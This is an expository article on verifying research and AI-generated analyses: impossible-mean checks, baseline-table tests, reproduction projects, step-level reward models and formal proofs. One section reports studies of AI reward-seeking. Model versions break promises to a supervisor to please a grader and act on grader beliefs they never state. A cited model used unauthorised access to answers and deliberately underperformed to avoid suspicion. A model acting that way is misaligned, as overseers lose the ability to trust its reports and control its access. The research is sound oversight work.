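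The example above could be a false alarm. If the authors had predicted the direction of the effect and used a one-sided test, which counts only results in that direction, the p-value would be half as large, and their 0.03 would be correct. Authors who apply the Bonferroni correction by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests will also report values that don't match the recomputed ones. Someone has to read the passage before calling a mismatch an error.

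The program also misses many results, because it recognises only those in the strict format of the American Psychological Association. In a thesis at Leiden University, Pleunes used AI to extract results in other formats with 97% to 99% accuracy. Better extraction doesn't help with the many medical papers that give a p-value but no test statistic, because they don't report the numbers needed to recalculate it.

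### Impossible averages

If 20 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 5, their answers might add up to 69, for an average of 3.45, or to 70, for an average of 3.50, but no total gives 3.47. Brown and Heathers (2017), in *The GRIM Test*, turned this into a check for what they called granularity-related inconsistency of means (GRIM). The checker multiplies the reported mean by the number of people (3.47 × 20 = 69.4), divides the whole numbers on either side by 20, and sees whether either result rounds to the reported mean. Similar arithmetic shows that the stem cell study that Cole and colleagues gave their readers contains an impossible figure, 18.1% of 200 patients, which would be 36.2 people.

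GRIM works best on small samples. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 endings from .00 to .99 can occur, so the test would catch about 80% of means with random decimals. With 50 people it would catch half, and with 100 or more it catches nothing, because every two-decimal mean is possible. Averaging several questions also weakens the test, since 20 people answering five questions give 100 answers in total.

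Brown and Heathers examined 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals and could test only 71 of them. Of those, 36 contained at least one impossible mean and 16 contained several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles, got nine positive replies, and confirmed at least one reporting error in each of the nine.

Some impossible means have an innocent cause. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the other 19 answers could add up to 66, for a mean of 3.47. The paper should have reported 19 answers, but its mean is right. Rounding can also make a correct mean look impossible. Eight answers that add up to 25 average 3.125, which some software rounds to 3.13 and some to 3.12. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) collects examples of misuse from journal debates and from PubPeer, a website where readers criticise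 published papers. It stresses that the test is valid only for whole-number data and a known sample size.

An AI agent that copies its numbers from software output should rarely fail either test. If its report contains an impossible mean, that number may well not have come from the analysis, so a check that takes seconds is still worth running.

### Baseline tables that are too alike or too different

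Most reports of randomised trials include a table comparing the groups before treatment. If researchers really assigned patients at random, any differences in that table are due to chance, and we know how large chance differences should be. The anaesthetist John Carlisle based a test on this.

If the ages in two groups of 50 patients have a standard deviation of 10 years, the standard error of the difference between their average ages is 10 × √(2/50), or 2 years. A gap of 8 years or more would arise by chance only about 6 times in 100,000. A gap of less than 0.1 years has about a 4% chance, which is not remarkable by itself, but the odds against five unrelated measurements all matching that closely are about ten million to one. Such close matches can suggest invented data, because people who invent data tend to forget how much real groups differ.

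In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) calculates a p-value for each continuous measurement, such as age or height, from the averages and standard deviations in the table. When the published figures are rounded too coarsely for that, he simulates the comparison. He then combines the results into one p-value for the trial.

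He had earlier applied the test to 5,087 trials in eight journals and found extreme p-values in more than 80, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials* reports that one consequence of the test was that journals retracted papers by Schietroma's group. Those papers had informed World Health Organization guidance on giving patients oxygen around surgery, and the organisation revised its advice.

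An extreme p-value can have causes other than fraud. The *New England Journal of Medicine* used a p-value threshold of 0.01 to decide which trials to investigate. One was PREDIMED, a large trial of Mediterranean diets with a p-value below 10⁻²¹. The journal retracted the paper, but Carlisle describes it as the only case he had detected that was not caused by deceit. Some participants had received the same diet as others in their household or clinic instead of being randomized individually.

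Even if every assumption held, a threshold of 0.01 would also flag about 51 sound trials out of 5,087 by chance. The assumptions often fail because measurements in the same patients are related. A group that happens to be taller will usually be heavier too, so a test that treats height and weight as independent counts the same chance difference twice.

The missed cases are a bigger problem. Carlisle later used other methods alongside the test and found false data in 73 trials. Baseline p-values were above 0.01 in 61 of them, so the test alone, with that threshold, would have caught about one in six.

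### Asking for the patients' data

Those 73 trials come from Carlisle's audit of all 526 randomised trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020 to the journal *Anaesthesia*, where he was an editor. For 153 of them he obtained individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were bad enough that a journal would have retracted it.

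| | Trials with patient data (153) | Trials without (373) |
|---|---|---|
| False data found | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Judged a "zombie" | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

The trials with spreadsheets were not a random sample, so part of the gap between the two groups reflects whom the journal asked for data. Until early 2019, Carlisle asked only when something had made him suspicious, such as an odd baseline table, copied text or an author with a bad record. After that, the journal routinely asked authors from seven countries that submitted many papers: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

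But suspicion can't explain all of it. Carlisle's table lists 108 spreadsheets from those seven countries after the policy changed, when requests to authors there no longer depended on suspicion. About 44% contained false data, the same share as in the whole group. Among all submissions, with or without spreadsheets, the share with detected false data rose from 4% before the change to 29% after it. Years of unnoticed problems are a more likely explanation for that rise than a sudden wave of fabrication.

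Carlisle's category of "false" data included impossible values and incorrect calculations, whether or not the authors knew about them, and he alone decided what counted. He acknowledged that his expectations about particular countries might have influenced his judgments. The 44% is therefore one experienced editor's estimate of how often such data contain serious irregularities, not a rate of fraud.

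His methods were simple. He coloured spreadsheet cells by value to reveal repetitions, plotted each column in the order the authors had supplied, and recalculated the reported averages and tests. In one trial, the same sequences of numbers recurred within a column, and the authors said that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. Occasionally he could find a problem from the paper alone, without the spreadsheet. One paper reported 32 rates, all with even numerators, which has a probability of about one in four billion if odd and even numerators are equally likely.

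This work is slow. A typical spreadsheet had about 4,600 cells. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on one with 536 rows and found copied blocks only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. By then his journal had published the trial. In another case he didn't notice anything wrong until the paper's fourth revision.

Later work at the same journal supports his main point. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley 2024) found that identifying a problematic trial often depended on having the patient data. The problematic trials all came from single hospitals or centres and tended to have fewer authors, but were otherwise hard to tell from the rest. *Ask, and it shall be given you* describes how, from June 2023 to February 2024, *Anaesthesia* asked for patient data and statistical code whenever it sent a randomised trial for review. Asking for data from every trial sent for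 review removes the selection that complicates Carlisle's comparison.

### Journals that run the code

Economics journals have more experience than medical journals in rerunning authors' code before publication. At the American Economic Association (AEA), data editor Lars Vilhuber runs a laboratory that does this. Its staff check where the data came from, whether the data and code are available, and whether the code produces the paper's tables and figures, according to the Labor Dynamics Institute's *AEA Data Editor*.

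The AEA Data Editor reports that the laboratory has received about 2,791 manuscripts since 2019 and now handles some 400 articles a year. It has written 4,470 reports, or 1.6 per manuscript, so authors often had to repair their files and resubmit them. Undergraduates do almost all the checks after about 20 hours of training. Rerunning code evidently takes much less expertise than judging whether it does the right thing. The association pays the students, but the data editor expects budget cuts.

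Checking also takes work from authors. Seibold, whose paper appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2021, submitted his files in August 2020, got a request for revisions in October and had the paper accepted in December. His data were confidential, so he spent a week at the German State Pension Fund rerunning everything, and found one small error. The journal's staff could not rerun the analysis, so they checked the files by hand.

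Requirements like these seem to work. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) used an AI-assisted system to rerun the analyses in 384 papers from three leading political science journals. They counted a paper as fully reproducible if its code gave the estimates in its regression tables. By this measure, 29.6% of papers were fully reproducible before the journals adopted transparency policies and 79.8% were afterwards. The comparison is observational and researchers' habits were changing anyway, so the policies may not explain the whole increase. Of the 251 papers with accessible files, 237 (94%) were fully reproducible, so the main obstacle was missing material rather than faulty code.

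### Large reproduction projects

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) separate three tasks that people call reproduction. A checker can rerun the original code on the same data, rebuild the analysis from the paper's description, or test whether the result holds under other reasonable analysis choices. How often a paper passes depends heavily on which task the checker attempts.

In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) drew 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 from 62 journals. Authors had shared data for only 24% of the papers. For some others, the project's analysts rebuilt the data set from the original sources. They called a result approximately reproduced if every figure came within 15% of the published one and any p-value within 0.05.

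| What the analysts had | Exactly reproduced | At least approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 75% | 88% |
| Data only | 43% | 73% |
| Original sources only | 11% | 38% |

Researchers who share code may be more careful, so the code itself may not explain the whole difference. Even when papers had both data and code, only about 63% could be reproduced with little more effort than running the program.

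*Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, 2026) covers 110 recent articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Volunteer teams, typically of three to five people, reproduced 85% of them and spent an average of 13 active days on the reproduction and further tests. Most of the journals had their own data editors, so this rate is probably close to the best that current practice achieves.

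In the largest medical example, *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues gave an AI agent 20 papers based on SEER, an American cancer registry, and had it rebuild each analysis. The agent reproduced 77% of 2,190 separate claims. A number counted as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published value.

Most of the 420 failures were not evidence of a mistake in the paper. Liu and colleagues traced 60% of them to missing or revised data, 11% to methods that the papers had not fully described, and another 11% to the agent's errors. A failed reproduction is therefore a reason to ask for the original files before accusing anyone.

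Rebuilding an analysis from a description is hard even with the right data. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 to reanalyse 180 published studies. Of the 169 studies where it produced a usable estimate, it reached the original conclusion in 80% but came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect in only 24%. Removing the methods section from the papers did not change the 24% figure, which suggests that the model was mostly choosing its own analysis.

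Human researchers had also reanalysed the data for 82 of the studies. The model matched the original conclusion in 95% of these, and the researchers matched it in 83%. This doesn't show that the model was more accurate, because the researchers could choose a different method, while the model was given the paper and told to test its specific claim.

### A reproducible analysis can be wrong

If researchers count each patient's legs as separate patients, rerunning their code will give the same misleading p-value. In a machine-checked proof, a computer verifies that each step follows from earlier ones, but a rerun only confirms that the data and code produce the reported numbers. It doesn't show whether the comparison group was suitable or the outcome was worth measuring.

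Code can also contain mistakes that a rerun repeats. Brodeur reports coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, including some whose results reproduced perfectly. The errors included large numbers of duplicated observations, a treatment variable with the wrong labels, and statistical models that differed from the ones in the article. Many did not affect the conclusions. Somebody had to read the code to find the errors. The true share of studies with errors is probably higher, because many authors had not supplied the raw data or the code that cleaned it.

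When the same teams tried other reasonable analyses, 72% of the originally significant estimates remained statistically significant in the same direction. The share fell to 45% when the teams measured the outcome differently, for example by sorting a continuous measure into categories. More experienced teams found the results less robust, so a novice's report of no problems is less reassuring than an expert's.

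A failed robustness check can be a false alarm too. The agent that reanalysed the cancer papers flagged a potentially major effect in 55 of 579 fully reproduced findings. Experts reviewed ten of the flagged cases and found that nine did not show an important change under a defensible alternative analysis. The tenth needed further review. Ten cases are too few to estimate the agent's precision reliably, but they show why a person should examine the proposed alternative before rejecting a finding.

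Even a correct and robust analysis describes only the data it used. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested 274 published claims with new evidence, and 151 (55%) gave a statistically significant result in the original pattern. Recalculating results from the original data could not have identified the other 123 with certainty.

### What an AI agent should leave behind

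An AI-generated analysis should be easier to rerun than a human one, because the agent's log can record every command it ran. Human analysts may correct a spreadsheet by hand and forget about it, or lose the files when they change jobs.

Rerunning an analysis can also be cheap. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) estimates that an AI agent cut researchers' effort by a factor of four to six in three case studies, for about $34 in model use. But in a genomics study, the agent could work alone only on stages that formal workflow software managed. An expert had to explain how the loose scripts fitted together, so better-organised files would have helped more than a more capable model.

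Running an agent's saved code again is different from giving the agent the original prompt again. The saved code should give identical numbers. Repeating the prompt starts a new analysis, in which the agent may make different choices, so a different answer doesn't mean the first calculation was wrong. Xu and Yang separated choices from calculations in their own system, where a language model decided what to run and how to deal with failures, while fixed versions of ordinary program code did all the calculations.

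They also treated running the code and verifying the results as separate steps. The same can be done for an AI-generated report. After the code has run without errors, a program can compare every number in the report with the output, rounded to the same number of decimals. Any number without a match needs an explanation, and this check would expose results that an agent invented.

For all this to work, whoever runs the agent should save:

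- **The data.** Keep an unaltered copy of the file the agent received, or at least a hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters a single value. The name of a database is not enough. When the SEER registry dropped Detroit from its 2022 release, it became impossible to recover some earlier groups of patients exactly from the current files.
- **The code and its surroundings.** This includes the steps that cleaned the data, the versions of all software, and the starting number for any random process, which makes the random draws repeatable.
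- **The instructions.** Keep the full prompt, any later messages from the user, and the exact version of the model.
- **The discarded analyses.** Keep every result the agent saw, from every run, including runs that the user abandoned.

The discarded analyses matter most for detecting a search for statistically significant results, because the final script can run perfectly without showing any trace of it. The software that executes the commands should produce the record, since the agent's summary may omit whatever it treated as unimportant.

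Medical data are often confidential, so a checker may not be able to get a copy. The AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy* offers a model, because it requires authors who can't share their data to still disclose the source to the data editor. For an AI-generated analysis, the hospital or registry that holds the data could run the saved code and send the checker the output. It should run the code in an empty workspace, starting from the original file, because code that works in the agent's workspace may depend on an intermediate file that nobody saved.

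## Checking an AI system's reasoning step by step

Rerunning an agent's code can confirm its numbers even if the agent chose an unsuitable test or drew a conclusion the numbers don't support. Step-level verification means judging each step separately to look for these faults. Researchers developed the method for mathematics, where a step is usually right or wrong. It is harder to apply to data analysis, where a step is often one reasonable choice among several.

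### How step scoring works

The checker first splits a solution into steps. In mathematics, a step might be a line of algebra. For a data-analysis agent, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats a piece of reasoning, the code that follows it and its output as one step. People, a model or a program then label the steps of many solutions as right or wrong. A process reward model learns from these labels to score the steps of new solutions, usually from 0 to 1. *ScalePRM* (2025) contrasts this with an outcome reward model, which judges only the final answer.

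Two early studies found advantages in training models on step labels, which mark whether each step of the reasoning is correct. Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that a model trained only on final answers solved about as many school maths problems as one trained on step labels, but more of its right answers rested on faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and found that a model trained on step labels was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers.

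Accurate labels take a lot of expert time. Labelling 1,860 steps in 200 AI-written solutions for *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test of step checkers, took mathematicians more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes a step. Qiu and colleagues had a language model do most of the labelling. Its labels matched those of human experts in 86 of 100 spot checks, so perhaps one label in seven is wrong.

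A program can label a step by having a model finish the solution many times from that point and counting how often it reaches the known answer. This shows only whether the step can lead to the right answer, not whether the step is right, and it can't be used when nobody knows the answer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports that a step scorer trained on automatically generated labels was very poor at locating errors.

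Steps matter because a long analysis has many places to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that 40 steps are all right is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

About a third of the agent's analyses would contain at least one error. To reduce that to one in 20, the agent could get at most about one step in 780 wrong.

Real errors are rarely independent. In *Hard2Verify*, 58% of the steps were right. If errors were independent at that rate, fewer than one in 100 nine-step solutions would be entirely correct. Yet even Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models that wrote the solutions, got 4 of its 72 entirely right. Errors came in clusters because Pandit and colleagues counted any step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong. The 40-step calculation assumes independent errors, so it is more useful as a warning than as a forecast.

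To judge a whole solution, the checker has to combine the step scores. Multiplying them treats each score as an independent probability, while taking the minimum judges the solution by its weakest step. Qiu and colleagues describe adding or averaging as typical. The choice can reverse the ranking of two analyses, as this invented example shows:

| Combined score | 40 steps, each scored 0.97 | 39 steps scored 0.999 and one scored 0.30 |
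|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Minimum | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The analysis with one very doubtful step has a slightly better average score. If that step is the choice of comparison group, the other 39 can't make up for it. Anyone who uses step scores should therefore look at the lowest score as well as the total.

### The bleeding trial, one step at a time

The trial that compared a drug (octreotide) with an injection for bleeding veins shows what a step-by-step check can and can't find. As Altman describes it, the researchers' argument ran roughly as follows:

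| Step | Sound by itself? |
|---|---|
| Reliably detecting a rise in success from 85% to 90% would take 900 patients per group | Yes |
| That is out of reach, so we will aim for 100 patients and accept a risk of missing a real difference | Debatable, but openly stated |
| The drug controlled the bleeding in 84% of patients and the injection in 90% (p = 0.55) | Yes |
| The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0 to 19 points | No |
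| The treatments are "equally effective" | No |

A program could find the wrong interval using arithmetic, without any medical knowledge. An interval of this kind normally extends equally far on both sides of the estimate. The estimate is 6 points and the upper end is 19, which is 13 points higher, so the lower end should be 6 − 13 = −7.

The same program could also flag a correct p-value as an error. With about 50 patients in each group, a standard test of 84% against 90% gives p = 0.37, while the published figure is 0.55. That figure matches a more cautious version of the test, with a correction for small samples. Both versions are legitimate, so checking the p-value requires knowing which one the researchers used.

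The conclusion takes judgement, because no calculation can settle how large a difference matters to patients with a dangerous bleed. The treatments might differ by as much as 19 points, and most doctors would probably say that is too large a difference to count them as equal.

The trial's worst fault is its size. With about 50 patients per group, a real rise from 85% to 90% would produce a significant result only about 12% of the time, compared with about 90% of the time with 900 per group. The researchers acknowledged that they had too few patients, and they could have run the same trial and honestly concluded that they couldn't tell which treatment was better. A method that scores each step by itself could miss the problem, because it appears only when a checker reads the last step alongside the first two.

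In mathematics too, the arithmetic can be correct when the argument is wrong. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a program that checked the equations in AI-written solutions to maths problems. Of the solutions that failed, 67.1% contained no false equation. The program flagged solutions based on a wrong plan less often than it flagged correct solutions.

### Finding the first wrong step

Most tests of step checkers require the checker to find the first wrong step in a solution or declare the whole solution sound. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains that the tests focus on the first error because later steps inherit it, and it is then unclear what it would mean for one of them to be correct.

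ProcessBench, a widely used test of this kind, consists of maths solutions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes its score as the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for flawed solutions and one for sound ones. The harmonic mean is low if either accuracy is low. A checker that approves every solution is right about all the sound ones but scores zero because it misses every flawed one.

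High scores on ProcessBench didn't carry over to harder problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*, which uses olympiad-level problems. GPT-5, the best of the 29 models tested on *Hard2Verify*, scored 69.7 when it only had to name the first error and 75.7 when it had to label every step. People using checklists similarly found more when they had to answer each item. The weaker models failed mainly because they marked almost every step as correct.

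Some newer models have the opposite fault of rejecting correct proofs. In *FaithSieve* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted only 8 of 197 flawed olympiad proofs but rejected 33 of 153 correct ones. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it was too strict, and still accepted 112 invalid ones. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. Stronger models have appeared since, so these rates are probably out of date. They still show why a single accuracy figure is not enough to choose a checker, especially when most steps are sound, because false flags can then outnumber real errors.

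How many false flags are tolerable also depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose an AI system revises every solution that the checker flags. It repairs a share R of the wrong ones and damages a share D of the right ones. According to *Detection Is Not Enough*, flagging helps only if the checker's precision is above

D / (R + D)

The measured repair rate was 12.3%. If the system also made 5% of correct solutions wrong (a hypothetical figure), at least 29% of the flags would have to be correct for revisions to do more good than harm. With so few repairs, even a perfect checker would have raised accuracy by only about five percentage points.

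Identifying the faulty step is harder than noticing that something is wrong. When *FaithSieve* gave GPT-5.4 formal evidence about each olympiad proof, the model's false rejections fell from 33 to 14. In 43 of its 65 remaining mistakes, it correctly judged that the proof was flawed but pointed to the wrong step.

One reason, given in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), is that an error may become visible only after the step that caused it. In the immigration survey, for example, missing incomes were coded as 999,996. An agent that failed to recode them when it loaded the data might show no sign of trouble until it reported an absurd average several steps later. A checker would be right to flag the average, but the agent might then fix only that number.

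A checker can also score well by guessing. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) examined 116 flawed runs by AI systems doing scientific work, and 68.1% of the first errors came at the first use of a tool. A checker that always named that step would be right just as often without reading anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) likewise finds that accuracy at identifying the decisive step mostly reflects where that step tends to fall. Anyone comparing checkers should therefore ask how well a fixed guess would have done.

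### Steps in a data analysis

When Qiu and colleagues tried process reward models from mathematics on data analysis, they found two recurring problems. One was that the models missed silent errors, which give a wrong result without an error message. In one case, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre zone around proposed roads on a map. The code ran and saved the image, but the zone wasn't in it, and the process reward model marked the step as correct.

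The models also penalized harmless mistakes too heavily. An agent that opens an unfamiliar file may ask for a column that doesn't exist, get an error message and then look up the right name. The failed command gives the agent information about the data, whereas a mistake in a mathematical proof makes everything after it suspect. Qiu and colleagues therefore built DataPRM, a process reward model that can run its own code on the data. It gives a score of 1 to a sound step, 0.5 to a correctable mistake and 0 to an irrecoverable one.

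In a test of DataPRM, a specialised step checker, an agent attempted each problem 16 times and the checker chose one answer. On DABStep, a set of data-analysis problems, the answers DataPRM chose were right 40.9% of the time, slightly better than the 38.0% from taking the most common answer. Process reward models from mathematics did worse than this majority vote, at between 23.6% and 34.2%.

*AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) used DataPRM differently, to give an agent feedback while it worked on machine-learning competitions. The paper compared DataPRM with a checker that periodically reviewed the agent's work against a list of criteria, such as whether the agent had compared its first working model with a stronger alternative. The checker could add criteria specific to the task. Each entry below is the average leaderboard percentile of the agent's best attempt out of five.

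| Checker | 38 easier competitions | 54 harder competitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| DataPRM, scoring each step | 54.6 | 23.1 |
| List of criteria, reading only | 63.0 | 31.8 |
| List of criteria, able to run code | 69.0 | 36.1 |

The agent did worse with step scores than without any checker. This doesn't prove that scoring steps is the wrong approach, because DataPRM is a small model and the other checker used the far more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. But some of the agent's most common faults would be hard to assign to a single step. In 68% to 84% of attempts, it tried too few kinds of model or kept repeating nearly identical experiments. Each experiment may have been fine, as each early step in the bleeding trial was.

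Being able to run code helped the checker because some faults do not show up in the log. In one competition, the agent had to identify spoken commands in 158,538 sound clips. A wrong file path made every clip load as silence, so the agent labelled all of them "unknown", and nothing in its log indicated an error. The checker opened the file of predictions, saw that every clip had the same probabilities and traced the fault to the path. Such checking accounted for 75% of the cost of a run on the harder competitions.

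Building checks into the software that runs the agent also helps. *Fail Loudly* (2026) describes a system that inspects the source data and tests each transformation as the agent works. Across 1,054 tasks, it produced 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for an earlier system, though more than a quarter of the tasks still ended in one. Mistakes in transforming data fell most, from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered results.

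These tests all have an answer key or a leaderboard, but a researcher with a new question has neither. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026), a survey of data agents, notes that reliable labels for the intermediate steps of open-ended analysis are difficult to obtain. Two competent statisticians may disagree about whether to adjust for differences between countries, so the correct label for that step isn't obvious.

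### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes verify every step of a proof with near certainty. Someone must first write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in enough detail for the computer to test each inference against fixed rules.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any team of human reviewers to read with the necessary care. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and errors were independent, the chance that the whole proof was correct would be about one in 24 million.

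A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They had checked four things:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted this statement in Mathlib.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same file.
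- The theorem that the code proves is that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several separately written checking programs accepted it.

The checkers did not need to understand the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks and confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also began a human-readable account, but his 265-page draft of 22 November still reduced the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

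Only the first of the four checks depends on human judgement, because no program can decide whether a formal statement captures what people mean. Much more of the work in statistics depends on such judgement. A formal system could prove that a test gives false positives at most 5% of the time if the observations are independent, but it could not prove that two operations by the same surgeon are independent, since that is a claim about surgeons. It also could not establish that a comparison group is suitable or that 19 percentage points are too many to ignore.

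Some features of formal proofs may still be useful outside mathematics. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) use a language model to rewrite an ordinary proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module, taking the modules it depends on as given. One olympiad solution showed early on that a set could not contain both a number and its negative, but later used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. With the two claims side by side, the model detected the mismatch.

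Mathematicians identified 24 errors in 16 research-level proofs written by AI systems. GPT-5.5 found 66% of these errors with this method and 54% without it, at about the same precision. The rewriting matters, because cutting a proof into steps and grading each in isolation did worse. In another test, a smaller model had eight attempts to find 109 errors that authors had later corrected in 100 mathematics papers, and it still missed about 40% of them.

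Barkallah and colleagues tested the idea only on mathematics, though they expect it to transfer to empirical science. An analysis of the bleeding trial, for example, could include a module with the premise "we found no significant difference among about 100 patients" and the conclusion "the treatments are equally effective." That would make it easy to see that the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises would also have to include the calculation that 900 patients per group were necessary, or the checker would again miss the connection between sample size and conclusion.

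### Whether the written reasoning shows what the model did

Software can record the commands and outputs in an agent's log, but the model writes the reasoning between them, and that reasoning may not be the real reason for the next command.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best current evidence on this. The researchers tested whether models try to please their grader, the automated process that scores their work during training. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed that tool to finish its task.

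The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports results for versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's beliefs about its grader clearly influenced its behavior.

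This motive often appeared in the written reasoning, but not always. In separate tests, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to suit it in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model acted to suit the grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues conclude that a model can act on such beliefs without stating them, and that even stated reasoning often doesn't match the final action.

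The reasoning is still worth reading because it can expose problems that don't show in the result. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Checking only the result would have shown a plausible, imperfect score. Incriminating reasoning is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but its absence is only weak evidence that there is none.

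Readers of medical papers face a similar difficulty with the methods section, which authors also write themselves, usually after they know the results. Altman quotes guidelines, shared by many journals, that ask for enough detail to let "a knowledgeable reader with access to the original data" verify the results. Such a reader can test the account instead of assuming that it is complete or candid.

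A checker can test the commands in an agent's log in the same way, by running them again, but testing a stated reason takes an experiment. Suppose an agent writes that it excluded a group of patients because their records were incomplete. The checker can give the agent a copy of the data in which the records are just as incomplete but those patients did better on the treatment. If the agent now keeps those patients, incomplete records were not the whole reason. Because agents vary from run to run, the checker would need to run the agent several times on both versions of the data.

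### When the checker's score becomes the target

Developers can use step scores to train a model as well as to check it. Qiu and colleagues trained one by giving equal weight to the final answer and to the average of DataPRM's step scores. It scored 78.7% on one set of data-analysis questions and 64.8% on another, higher on both than a model trained on final answers alone.

The model may learn to earn high scores in ways that don't improve the analysis. Averaging the step scores makes this easy. If an analysis has four steps and one is fatally wrong, its average is 0.75. Adding 16 correct but trivial steps raises the average to 0.95 without fixing the error. Qiu and colleagues partly guard against this by making the last step's score match whether the final answer is correct, but this only works when the correct answer is known.

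A score can become less reliable when it is used to choose among more answers, even if no model is trained on it. When Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B chose the best of 4 attempts at each DABStep problem, it picked a right answer 29.6% of the time. With 8 attempts, this fell to 26.9%, and with 16 to 24.0%. More attempts should include more right answers, but they also gave the scorer more chances to overrate a wrong one.

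Training can strengthen a model's tendency to favor the grader. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 increasingly favored the grader over users and developers during training. They also measured how far a model's coding style shifted with its beliefs about the grader. The average shift was 33 percentage points for an unmodified version of gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

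Once developers have trained a model on a checker's scores, that checker's approval is weaker evidence that the model's analysis is sound. Reviewers should therefore rely mainly on checks not used in training, and should avoid telling the model exactly which steps they will examine.

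## Using AI systems as checkers

Researchers have also tested AI systems on the reviewer's task of finding out whether a whole paper contains any errors. This is harder than a step checker's task of judging one step at a time.

### Errors that authors admitted

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 83 recent papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. They gave this collection, called SPOT, to ten AI models, figures included, and asked them to find every error. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its flags matched a known one. That works out to a little over 300 flags, of which about 19 matched known errors.

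Newer results look far better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes PAT, which divides a paper into segments and uses more computing on the difficult ones. PAT, running on the model Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 89.7% of the 29 errors in equations and proofs in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single request to the same model found 55.2%.

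Part of that rise comes from a change in the test. The 21.1% covers all of SPOT, where almost a third of the errors are duplicated or manipulated images, and o3 found none of those. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found 62.6% within four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also graded more leniently, accepting any logically equivalent description of an error. Because the papers and their retractions are public, newer models' training data may include them.

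The PAT test results don't include how many flags were wrong. SPOT also provides little evidence about checking statistics, because only four of the errors in it concern statistical reporting and two concern the set-up of an experiment.

### Planted errors and false flags

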